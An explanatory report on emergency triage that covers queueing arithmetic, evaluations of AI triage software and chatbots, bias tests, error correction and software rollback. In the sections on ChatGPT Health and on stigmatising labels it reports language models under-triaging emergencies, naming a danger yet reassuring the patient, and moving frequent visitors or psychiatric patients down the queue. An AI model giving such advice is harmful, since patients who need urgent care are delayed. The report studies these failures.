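The wait is this long, even though the doctor has time to spare, because patients arrive in bunches and the doctor can't use the idle time between bunches to see patients who haven't arrived yet.

If urgent patients go first, they still have to wait for any treatment already in progress. The doctor is busy five-sixths of the time and a treatment in progress has ten minutes left on average, so this part of the wait averages 8.3 minutes. They also wait for urgent patients who came earlier. Urgent patients take up a sixth of the doctor's time, which brings their mean wait to 8.3/(1 − 1/6) = 10 minutes. Non-urgent patients wait for everyone already there and for any urgent patients who arrive in the meantime, so their mean wait is 10/(1 − 5/6) = 60 minutes.

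The average across all patients is still 50 minutes (a fifth of 10 plus four-fifths of 60). Prioritizing some patients shifts waiting time to others without reducing the total.

If the nurse enters an urgent patient as non-urgent, that patient waits 60 minutes on average instead of 10. The 60-minute average includes the one patient in six who finds the doctor free and doesn't wait. The rest wait 72 minutes on average. About 9% of non-urgent patients wait longer than two and three-quarter hours, the longest anyone could take to notice the mistake in the dizzy woman's case.

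A manager can't detect these mistakes from the department's average wait. Even if the nurse put half of all urgent patients in the wrong line, the average would stay at 50 minutes, because shorter waits for other patients would offset the longer waits for the misplaced ones.

Crowding greatly lengthens the delay caused by misclassification. If arrivals rise by a tenth, from 5 to 5.5 an hour, an urgent patient assigned the right level waits about 11 minutes, barely longer than before, while one assigned the wrong level waits about 135 minutes. The department can therefore seem to protect urgent patients well on a busy night while those it has failed to recognise wait more than twice as long as usual.

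### Reassessment

An override after 30 minutes can shorten the rest of the wait but can't recover the time already lost. The table shows the average wait for an urgent patient whom the nurse entered as non-urgent, by when someone rechecks the patient and corrects the level. After the correction, the patient waits about 12 more minutes, slightly longer than the usual 10, because the doctor is certain to be busy at that point.

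| When a nurse rechecks the patient | Average total wait |
|---|---|
| Correct level on arrival | 10 minutes |
| After 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| After 30 minutes | 27 minutes |
| After 60 minutes | 38 minutes |
| After two hours | 50 minutes |
| Never | 60 minutes |

These averages include patients whom the doctor reaches before the check, and they assume that the check always finds the error. If a nurse rechecks every half hour but notices the error only half of the time, the average wait is about 35 minutes, which is still shorter than with one perfect check after an hour.

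Checking waiting patients every half hour also takes nursing time. With about four patients waiting at any moment, there are about eight checks an hour. At two minutes each, these take more than a quarter of one nurse's time. Crowded departments, where checks matter most, have more patients to check.

A check helps only if it finds something new, such as that a dizzy patient can't walk. Software has the same limitation, and researchers rarely test how it responds to new information. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests the advice language models give patients, points out that a test based on a single snapshot can't show whether a system updates its advice as the patient reveals more.

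### Why raising and lowering a level carry different risks

If the nurse wrongly enters a non-urgent patient as urgent, that patient waits 50 minutes less, and the others wait 50 minutes more in total. Other non-urgent patients bear 48 minutes of this delay, and genuinely urgent patients bear about 2. If the nurse instead enters an urgent patient as non-urgent, that patient waits 50 minutes more, other urgent patients wait 2 minutes less in total, and non-urgent patients wait 48 minutes less in total.

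Let a minute of waiting harm an urgent patient k times as much as a non-urgent one. In units of one minute's harm to a non-urgent patient, the net harm of each mistake is

- Over-triage: 48 + 2k − 50 = 2(k − 1)
- Under-triage: 50k − 2k − 48 = 48(k − 1)

Under-triage is 24 times as harmful as over-triage for any k above 1. In this queue, a rule that unnecessarily upgraded 20 patients to prevent one under-triage would do slightly more good than harm.

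That ratio applies only while upgrades are rare. As more patients receive an urgent level, it protects each of them less.

| Patients labelled urgent | Wait in the urgent line | Wait in the other line |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 40% | 12.5 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 60% | 17 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 100% | 50 minutes | Nobody left |

Software that labelled everyone urgent would miss no urgent patients, but it wouldn't help them. The model also leaves out the beds, tests and unnecessary treatment that a level 2 patient may receive. Even so, it may help explain why departments tolerate so much over-triage. Sax and colleagues estimated about nine over-triaged visits for each under-triaged one, well below 24, although their count covers all five levels, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

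Staff also tend to take longer to notice a mistaken downgrade than a mistaken upgrade. A doctor soon sees a patient whom the nurse wrongly raised to level 2, while a patient wrongly downgraded stays in the waiting room, where fewer people are watching. This delay is the main argument for letting software raise a triage level but never lower it.

Some language models already tend to triage cautiously. INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, describes a test in which a model chose the exact ESI level in 56% of cases, compared with 59% for humans. But the model under-triaged only 2 of 100 cases.

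### AI-informed triage in three American departments

The largest evaluation of such a system in use is *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (2025), by Taylor and colleagues. It covers the system described at the start of this section, which three departments in one health system introduced between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before its introduction at each site (83,404 visits in total) with the 180 days after (91,244 visits).

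Levin and colleagues summarise how the levels changed.

| Acuity level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

Taylor and colleagues report that nurses also became better at identifying patients at risk of critical illness, even though fewer patients received levels 1 and 2. This is more impressive than catching more critically ill patients by upgrading more people, because it suggests that the departments sorted patients better.

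The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the software. Taylor and colleagues found the most notable changes in flow among critically ill patients and those who needed emergency surgery.

Relabelling patients in the simple queue could not have shortened the average wait, because every patient needed the same doctor for the same time on average. The real departments had a fast track, so moving a patient from level 3 to level 4 could lead to quicker care there. The share of patients in levels 4 and 5 rose by almost half, and the gain depends on the fast track having space and on these patients having minor problems.

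### Which nurses' overrides helped

Taylor and colleagues also grouped nurses by how often they agreed with the software. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) quotes their finding that nurses who often agreed generally performed better than the software alone, while nurses who rarely agreed always performed worse.

A nurse who accepted every recommendation would perform as well as the software. The high-agreement nurses outperformed it, so their overrides must have been right more often than wrong, or at least right in the cases that mattered. The low-agreement nurses' overrides must have made their performance worse overall.

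Persuading low-agreement nurses to agree more would not necessarily make them perform like high-agreement nurses. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the high-agreement nurses may have had better clinical judgement, which would let them recognise good recommendations and reject bad ones. Nurses with better judgement will agree more often with any reasonably accurate system, even if they learn nothing from it.

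A study at Mount Sinai in New York found less benefit from combining nurses and software. epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) summarises the results for 46,912 visits to six emergency departments. Nurses correctly predicted whether a patient would be admitted in 81.6% of cases, and a machine-learning model did so in 85.4%. Combining the two sets of predictions did no better than the model alone. Admission may be easier to predict from past records than sudden deterioration, so a nurse at the bedside would have less to add.

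### How far the evaluation can be trusted

Taylor and colleagues did not randomise patients, nurses or departments. The 180 days before and after each introduction fall in different halves of the year, when emergency departments see different illnesses. The staggered start reduces this problem, but with only three sites it probably doesn't remove it.

Visits rose by 9.6%, which Levin and colleagues attribute to the capacity that shorter stays created. Some of the increase may have happened anyway, since American emergency departments were recovering visits they had lost in the pandemic. Whatever caused the increase, more arrivals should lengthen the wait, as in a simple queue, so the shorter stay is still notable. But the analysis leaves out the 2.2% of visits in which the patient left before staff had decided what to do next. Some of those patients may have left because they had waited too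 long, which is the harm that under-triage causes.

The evaluation also did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so it can't show whether earlier recognition prevented deaths or lasting disability. Better prediction of intensive care admission or death in hospital would not necessarily have helped the dizzy woman, because her stroke might have led to neither.

Several of the researchers have a commercial interest in the results. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same project, lists three authors with positions at Beckman Coulter Diagnostics. Hospitals have a financial interest too. Levin and colleagues estimate that the extra visits raised the three departments' operating margin over the 180 days by $12.6 million if most costs were fixed, but by $0.9 million if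 costs rose with each visit. If the higher estimate is right, a hospital could have good financial reason to buy the system before anyone knew whether patients did better.

### What a good ranking does not establish

Most research on triage software measures discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It is the probability that the model gives a patient who later deteriorates a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

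In the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Ashour (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. Only four were similar enough to pool for predicting critical illness or deterioration in adults. Their pooled AUC was 0.874 (95% CI 0.845 to 0.898). Results varied across these studies much more than chance would explain, so the expected range for a new hospital is wider, from 0.803 to 0.922. In the four studies that allowed a direct comparison with conventional triage, the AI-assisted models scored 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

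Ashour warns that this does not establish better performance at the cut-offs hospitals would use, better outcomes for patients, or readiness for use. For example, suppose a software update halves every patient's estimated risk. The ranking doesn't change, so neither does the AUC. But with the 5% cut-off used above, a patient whose estimated risk falls from 8% to 4% drops from level 2 to level 3. The two versions would look equally good in a study that reported only the AUC, although the updated one would send many more sick patients to the waiting room.

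Even with well-chosen cut-offs, a better recommendation helps patients only if the nurse accepts it, the department has a free bed, and earlier treatment improves the outcome. The Copenhagen software identified cardiac arrests sooner than dispatchers did, but it made no clear difference to whether dispatchers recognised them.

Ashour also projects that AI-assisted triage would lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false escalations per 10,000 visits, under assumed rates of illness and assumed cut-offs. If the low ends of the two ranges occur together, and likewise the high ends, that is three or four unnecessary escalations for each additional critical illness caught, a very good ratio by the standard of the simple queue. However, no hospital has observed these figures, and the review found many studies weak on external validation (testing a model on patients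 from a different place than the one where it was trained).

### A language model and 76 emergency patients

Language models can read a nurse's free-text notes, which older triage software mostly reduces to a chief complaint. The best-known test of a language model in emergency medicine appeared in *Science* in 2026. Researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI model the records of 76 real emergency patients. They graded its diagnoses at three points, from triage to admission, and compared them with those of two experienced physicians, according to an NPR report quoted on Slashdot.

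Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an AI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. With 76 patients, the difference is about nine cases, so chance could explain a good part of it. The researchers said the results did not support replacing doctors and called for trials in actual care.

Coronis Health's *AI in the ER* notes that the model was o1-preview. OpenAI has since replaced it several times, so the 67% is not an estimate of what current models can do.

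The study tested diagnosis, not the choice of acuity level, and it is possible to get one right without the other. A nurse who can't name the dizzy woman's illness can still assign her level 2 because she is unable to stand. A system can also name an illness correctly but misjudge how soon it needs treatment, as OpenAI's consumer product did in another test.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their medical records, connect data from health apps, and ask it for advice directly. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day. Many of these questions amount to triage at home. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major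 reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health over three days in January 2026 (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). According to the study's log, it ran on GPT-5 mini with extended reasoning, and OpenAI has since released newer models. The researchers wrote 60 patient descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, which gave 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now.

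The AI system under-triaged patients in 51.6% of its responses about emergencies and over-triaged them in 64.8% of its responses about people who could safely stay at home. The 51.6% figure became the headline result, but it comes from 64 responses about only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). The researchers also tested four emergencies with more obvious signs.

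| Emergency | Information given | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | With test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | Symptoms and history only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | With test results | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms and history only | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis, aortic dissection | Both | 0 of 128 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. Across all six emergencies, the product under-triaged in 17% of its responses. This rate is no better an estimate of its overall safety, because it still depends on which illnesses the researchers chose, and the full set has more easy illnesses than hard ones.

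In the asthma case, the patient had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief, and in the version that included test results, those results pointed to approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health repeatedly cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In one ketoacidosis response, it named the condition correctly but gave the same advice. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, Mount Sinai's account of the study, notes this pattern of recognising danger but still reassuring the patient.

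Alerts for suicidal users were also inconsistent. In a case where the user had identified a method, a crisis message appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only symptoms and history, but never when it also included laboratory values and vital signs.

### The retest

The researchers' instructions required a single-letter answer and forbade clarifying questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much these restrictions affected the results. It tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia.

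In a preliminary experiment with the researchers' own asthma case, the answer format greatly affected two models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care, the correct answer, in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were correct in all 25 attempts in each format.

The researchers then gave the 60 original descriptions to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, the same two Claude models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Free-text answers no longer had an advantage. With the original instructions, 81.8% of answers fell within the acceptable range, close to ChatGPT Health's 80.0% on the same descriptions. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions in a patient's ordinary language, the figure was 78.7% with free-text answers and 84.4% when the models had to choose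 a letter.

On the four descriptions behind the 51.6%, the models under-triaged in 17% of responses with the original instructions, 50% when they could answer freely, and 21% when the description was rewritten and they had to answer with a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not repeat all 16 variations, so the closest comparison for ChatGPT Health is one failure in four, which is far too small a sample to show whether the newer models were safer. All three companies have since released newer models.

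Much of the dispute concerns what counts as an emergency recommendation. Every free answer counted as under-triage in the retest had advised same-day care, which was scored as "24 to 48 hours". In 60% of free answers, the model also told the patient to seek more urgent care if some further sign was present. A physician reviewed 23 answers, chosen to include difficult ones, and rated 20 as safe. The physician often disagreed with the original study's standard.

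The retest is good evidence against treating 51.6% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies, but weaker evidence that their advice is safe. "Go today" may be adequate for one person with asthma and too slow for another. Conditional advice works only if patients can reassess themselves, and someone who is breathless, frightened and alone may struggle to do that.

Whatever its legal status, the consumer product also has no clinician positioned to override it, and the user may be the only person who sees the recommendation. The dizzy woman's husband could call a nurse when her speech became slurred because they were already in the hospital. Someone who follows advice to wait a day is neither in view of staff nor in a queue to see a doctor. Users can ignore the advice, but they asked because they didn't know what to do. The over-triage will also lengthen the wait for other patients by sending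 in people who could have stayed at home.

In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that the decisive test of patient-facing software is how it performs in real triage, where he thinks clinicians still perform better. Neither the original study nor the retest followed what real users did after reading the advice.

### Labels that move patients down

A recommendation can also depend on facts that have little to do with how sick the patient is. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes an experiment on this by Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October. Using real emergency records from Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess, the researchers paired patients who had looked equally sick on arrival, although only one of them later deteriorated. They asked several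 language models which patient to treat first, then added one detail to the summary of the patient who would deteriorate and asked again.

The team ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. With neutral clinical information, the models picked the right patient well above chance. Describing that patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department made a model switch to the wrong one in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and the effect was harmful in every model and dataset. Mentioning a psychiatric history caused the same switch in up to 9.5%. Alexander doesn't name the models but reports that the results varied a great deal between them.

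These percentages don't directly measure how much less accurate a model would be in use. The researchers added the label only to the patient who deteriorated, so any move down the queue was a mistake. In real records, the label might also move down patients who could safely wait. Comparing different wordings avoids this problem. "Established patient with multiple chronic conditions" and a stigmatising description of the same history convey roughly the same medical facts, but the stigmatising version raised the rate of harmful switches in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, a difference that is hard to justify medically.

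In Jarrett and colleagues' study, adding the patient's race, language or insurance status did not cause consistent harmful changes. Earlier studies did find bias. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, reported persistent biases involving combinations of sex and race. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) found discriminatory behaviour when it varied 32 characteristics that can stand in for a patient's background. The studies used different models and measures. Jarrett and colleagues judged each choice by what later happened to the patient, and a model may change its answer with a patient's race without consistently giving the sicker patient lower priority.

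In the ChatGPT Health study, race and gender had no statistically significant effect. Among clear cases that needed a doctor within two days, the product under-triaged Black patients in 17.0% of responses and white patients in 14.3%. The margin of error included a doubling or more of the odds of under-triage, so the study can't rule out a serious difference. An anchoring statement, a sentence intended to steer the product's judgement, had a much clearer effect, raising the share of shifted recommendations in borderline cases from 3.3% to 13.3%.

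Jarrett and colleagues compared pairs of patients rather than a full waiting room, used records from only two academic hospitals, and collected answers that did not affect anyone's care. But a nurse would find the kind of error they found difficult to override, because staff often take frequent visitors and psychiatric patients less seriously too. If the nurse already doubts the patient's complaint, a recommendation of level 3 will be another case of false confirmation. Before installing a system, a hospital could check for this error by running past patients' records through the software with and without the label and comparing the recommended levels with the patients' outcomes.

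## What can be undone in treatment, orders and software

A hospital that finds its triage software is moving psychiatric patients down the queue can switch it off the same day, but this does not help patients who have already waited too long. Software rollback prevents later errors, while clinical reversal begins after a patient has been treated. Of the three kinds of undoing, only cancelling an order in time can spare the patient the wrong treatment altogether.

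### Clinical reversal

Clinical reversal usually begins when somebody notices harm, such as bleeding, or learns that a treatment was a mistake. A doctor then orders a countermeasure, which a pharmacist and a nurse often have to prepare and give. How much the countermeasure restores depends on the original decision.

| Original decision | What staff can do | Time to take effect | What it restores | What may remain |
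|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving dabigatran, an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents clots) | Give idarucizumab, an antibody fragment that binds the drug | Minutes | Normal clotting | Damage from bleeding so far, and a renewed risk of clots |
| Giving a clot-dissolving drug | Stop any infusion and replace clotting proteins | Minutes to hours | Some ability to clot | Brain tissue that a haemorrhage has destroyed |
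| Intubation (placing a breathing tube in the windpipe) | Let the sedation wear off and remove the tube | Hours to days | Breathing without a machine | Throat injury, pneumonia or muscle weakness |
| Missing a treatment window | Look for another treatment that still works | Varies | None of the lost time | Damage done during the delay |

Dabigatran comes closest to being fully reversible, but its antidote, idarucizumab, works against no other anticoagulant. Doctors reverse warfarin with vitamin K, which takes hours, or with concentrated clotting factors, which work faster. If the patient's record lists the wrong anticoagulant, the doctor may choose the wrong antidote. Reversing an anticoagulant also brings back the clotting risk it was controlling, so a doctor who does so because of a false bleeding warning may expose the patient to a stroke.

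Staff have longer to change their minds with some clot-dissolving drugs than with others. Alteplase is given as a short injection followed by an hour-long infusion. If a nurse stopped the dizzy woman's infusion after ten minutes, she would have received about a quarter of the dose. Tenecteplase is a single injection, so she would have received the full dose within seconds. If she then bled, doctors could try to replace fibrinogen, a clotting protein that these drugs deplete, but the evidence that this improves recovery is weak.

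Removing a breathing tube takes seconds, but the patient must first be awake enough to breathe and keep the throat clear. The illness that led to the intubation can delay this for days. Sedation also prevents doctors from checking some symptoms, such as whether the patient sees double or has trouble walking.

A missed treatment window cannot be undone. If staff discovered the woman's stroke at three in the afternoon, an hour and a half after the usual limit for the drug, her doctor would have to look for a treatment with a longer window, such as removing the clot through a catheter. If she wasn't eligible for one, only supportive care and rehabilitation would be left.

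The times in the table start when staff give the countermeasure. Recognising a haemorrhage, confirming it on a scan and fetching the antidote can take much longer, so the five minutes the earlier model allowed for acting on a correction would often be too short here.

### Order cancellation

The doctor who entered a wrong order may notice the mistake, or a pharmacist or nurse may question it. Withdrawing the order takes seconds. If nobody has acted on it, the only possible effect on the patient is a delay in getting a different order they needed. Withdrawal is too late if the nurse has already given the drug, or gives it before learning that the order was withdrawn.

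Hospital software logs withdrawn orders, so researchers can use them to count mistakes that nobody reports. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, tested a measure called retract-and-reorder. It finds cases where a clinician places an order for one patient, withdraws it within 10 minutes, and places the same order for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. For example, it would flag a doctor who orders a CT scan for one man, cancels it three minutes later and immediately orders it for the man in the next bed.

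To validate the measure, researchers telephoned clinicians soon after these events to ask what had happened. Of 223 events, 170 were wrong-patient orders (76.2%, 95% confidence interval 70.6% to 81.9%). The others included coincidences, such as a doctor cancelling a duplicate order and then ordering the same thing for another patient. Adelman and colleagues estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, or about 14 a day.

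The interviews also showed that interruptions accounted for 80.6% of these errors. Doctors clicking on a neighbouring name in a list, which researchers had suspected was the cause, accounted for only 10.6% (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026, *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*).

Retract-and-reorder events are frequent enough to serve as the outcome of a large trial. Adelman and colleagues randomised 4,028 clinicians to normal ordering, an alert to verify the patient's identity, or a screen that required them to re-enter identifying details. The alert reduced the odds of an event by 16%, and re-entry reduced them by 40%.

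A later trial challenged a national recommendation. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019) randomised 3,356 clinicians at a New York health system to a limit of one or four open patient records. Wrong-patient orders occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 ordering sessions with the one-record limit and 88.0 with the four-record limit, a difference easily explained by chance. But clinicians allowed four records usually had only one open when they placed orders, so the trial was a weak test of working with several open.

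Preventing wrong-patient orders also takes time. NEJM Journal Watch describes a safety pause at five New York emergency departments that made doctors wait at least 2.5 seconds and then confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per thousand, and each error averted took 1.5 hours of doctors' time. Showing a photograph of the patient on the screen may take less time. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found that, in one children's hospital system, the odds of such an event were 40% lower when the record included a photograph, though the photographs were not assigned at random.

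### The errors that cancellation counts miss

The retract-and-reorder count leaves out any order that nobody withdraws, even one that kills the patient. Spector and colleagues acknowledge this limit but defend the measure, arguing that near misses have the same causes as harmful errors and happen up to 100 times as often. Clinicians may make both kinds of error for the same reasons, but whether someone notices the error in time depends on other factors.

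Suppose clinicians place 100 orders for the wrong patient and withdraw 50 in time. The measure counts the 50 withdrawn orders, and the other 50 reach patients. If training helps clinicians notice 80, the count rises to 80 and care appears to have worsened, even though only 20 errors reach patients. If exhausted staff notice only 20, the count falls to 20 and care appears to have improved, even though 80 errors reach patients. In the 2019 trial, the emergency department's rate was about 20 times the outpatient rate, but the true ratio could be higher or lower, depending on how often staff in each setting catch their mistakes.

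The logs do show how quickly clinicians catch the errors they notice. In one year at Spector and colleagues' health system, clinicians withdrew 385,965 of 21.4 million orders within 30 minutes. The group also examined 151 medication orders that a clinician withdrew and re-entered with only the frequency changed, and judged 130 to be frequency errors. Of those withdrawn within half an hour, 47% were withdrawn in the first five minutes and 65% in the first ten, which is close to the curve that the earlier model assumed. The model also assumed that staff eventually notice nearly every error, which these figures can't test.

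The measure is better suited to slips than to the mistakes that decision support is likely to cause. A doctor who orders a scan for the wrong man soon finds that the right man has no scan, but nothing similar alerts a nurse who accepts a plausible but wrong level 3. Even if a hospital applied the method to triage levels, it would not count the dizzy woman's case, because the nurse changed her level after 90 minutes and in response to new symptoms. Spector and colleagues treat changes prompted by new information as false positives. Their searches also exclude withdrawals by a different clinician and computer-generated orders, so a hospital whose software placed orders automatically would need another way to count its errors.

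### Version control and silent running

Software rollback begins when staff complaints or monitoring suggest that a model has become unsafe. The hospital or the manufacturer then restores an earlier version, or switches the model off and returns to the previous workflow. The technical change may take minutes if the hospital has prepared for it, but much longer otherwise.

Restoring an earlier version requires version control, a record of every release and everything it depended on. For triage software, that includes the model, the cut-offs that turn its scores into triage levels, and the rules that convert the hospital's records into the model's inputs. Suppose a hospital changes how it codes chief complaints and updates the model at the same time. If it then restores only the old model, that model will receive codes it can't process, and the rollback may do more harm than the update.

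Software that learns continuously from its users has no obvious earlier version to restore. Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, argues that such learning should be reversible rather than fast, because one clinician's mistaken correction can affect other cases. Zhu reports no experiment and discusses software that outlines structures in medical images, but the argument applies equally to a triage model that learned from nurses' overrides.

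A hospital can also look for faults before anyone relies on a model. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, suggest running a model silently in a new setting, where it makes predictions about real patients that clinicians don't see. The hospital can then compare the predictions with what happened. Bad recommendations don't harm patients during a silent run, but the hospital doesn't learn how nurses respond to the recommendations.

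### Michigan's sepsis warnings

A model's performance can deteriorate even when nobody has changed the model. Finlayson and colleagues use the term dataset shift for a mismatch between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. Their main example is the University of Michigan's hospital, which used a sepsis warning model from the electronic health record company Epic Systems. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first patient with COVID-19, nurses reported too many warnings, and the hospital's AI committee switched the warnings off. The pandemic had brought in many patients whose fevers were not caused by bacterial sepsis.

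Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the warnings the model generated in four health systems, including Michigan's. They aligned each hospital's counts by the week of its first COVID-19 case.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Warnings a day | Share of patients with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
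| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

An automatic monitor might have reacted a week or two before Michigan did. The share of patients with a warning was already higher in the second week than in any of the previous nine weeks, and by the third week the rise was unmistakable. The number of warnings was still normal in the second week because the hospitals were emptying, so a monitor that tracked only the number would have reacted later. (These are pooled figures, and Michigan's own may have risen at a different time.)

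Warnings may have risen partly because more patients needed them. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the rise doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate. The pause was still reasonable, since even correct warnings can overwhelm nurses during an emergency.

Michigan's model also missed sepsis cases, which nurses were less likely to notice than too many warnings. A later study used the hospital's records from 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic. NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, reports that the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, or 67%. Monitoring for change can't find a fault that was present from the start, because the faulty performance becomes the baseline.

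### How many patients pass through before detection

An invented example shows how long a fall in sensitivity can go unnoticed. An emergency department sees 200 patients a day, of whom 1% are critically ill. Its triage software recommends level 1 or 2 for 90% of the critically ill patients before an update, but only 75% after it.

The hospital checks the software's recommendations for critically ill patients in batches of 40 and investigates if the software missed eight or more. At the old sensitivity, about 4% of batches would trigger a false alarm by chance, or roughly three in four years. At the new sensitivity, 82% of batches would trigger an investigation.

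Let n be the number of confirmed cases in a batch, π the share of patients with the condition, r the number of patients a day, and L the days it takes to confirm what was wrong with each one. If the fall coincides with the start of a batch, the number of patients who pass through before detection is at least

n/π + rL

If each case takes a week to confirm, 40/0.01 + 200 × 7 = 5,400 patients would pass through over 27 days. About 54 of them would be critically ill, and the software would miss 13 or 14 instead of the usual five. If the first batch doesn't trigger an investigation, which happens about 18% of the time, at least 4,000 more patients would pass through.

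Detecting a fall in sensitivity takes far longer for rare conditions. For an illness that affects one patient in a thousand, collecting 40 cases would take 200 days and 40,000 patients. The hospital could use smaller batches, but it would have to accept more false alarms or miss moderate falls in sensitivity. A total failure would be obvious sooner, because five consecutive misses would almost never happen by chance if sensitivity were 90%.

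Monitoring the recommendations is faster because it doesn't have to wait for outcomes. It would have caught the change at Michigan, but it would probably miss this one. If the software normally recommends level 1 or 2 for 50 patients a day, the fall in sensitivity removes about one such recommendation every three days. Checking outcomes can also miss cases, such as a critically ill patient whom staff send home and who then goes to another hospital.

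The hospital would also need about 27 days to detect this fault if it ran the update silently before release. Nurses would keep using the old version during that time, which would avoid about eight additional misses. If the update were better, however, patients would wait 27 days for the improvement.

### Change control plans

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI products before sale, and a significant update can require another review. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for future updates in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them. The earlier version (2024) divides this method into data management, retraining,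 performance evaluation and update procedures.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed updates without a new submission, provided it follows the plan exactly. An update that is not in the plan or can't meet the plan's acceptance criteria needs a new submission, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains. The guidance is non-binding.

For example, a plan might allow a manufacturer to release a retrained version of its triage model if that version identifies at least 88% of critically ill patients in a specified test. If it identifies only 86%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan, and hospitals keep the version they have. A version that reaches 90% can be released, but its sensitivity may still fall to 75% at a hospital whose patients or records differ from those in the test. Hospitals therefore still need monitoring to catch failures that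 don't show up in testing.

### Correcting the software partway through a case

Rollback changes the software for every patient, but a clinician may also be able to correct an AI system about one patient and let it continue with the case. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, tested whether the system's decisions after such a correction are safe.

Researchers tested seven AI systems, including general language models and models built for medicine, on 300 cases presented in stages. The cases came from cardiology patients in China and the United States and from written teaching cases. At each stage, the system received only the information available by then and recommended tests, treatment and where the patient should go next. None of the recommendations affected a real patient, but reviewers rated their potential harm from 0 to 3. Mild harm was minor or easily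 reversed, while severe harm included permanent disability and death.

When a system made its first serious error, the researchers made four copies of the case at that point and continued each with different feedback. The first copy received none. The second received only a message that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider. The third received a structured correction listing the problem, the right action and the reason for it, acceptable next steps, and any false facts to retract. The fourth received the same correction in ordinary prose. Clinicians rated 150 of these errors without knowing which copy had received which feedback.

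| Outcome | Told to reconsider | Structured correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error gone at the next decision | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Error gone, and the next decision defensible and without serious risk | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated unsafe problem within two decisions | 19.7% | 30.2% |

The prose correction removed 72.6% of errors, so the benefit came almost entirely from the correction's content rather than its format. A system that receives only a rejection usually fails to identify the error, which is a problem for hospital software that gives clinicians only a reject button.

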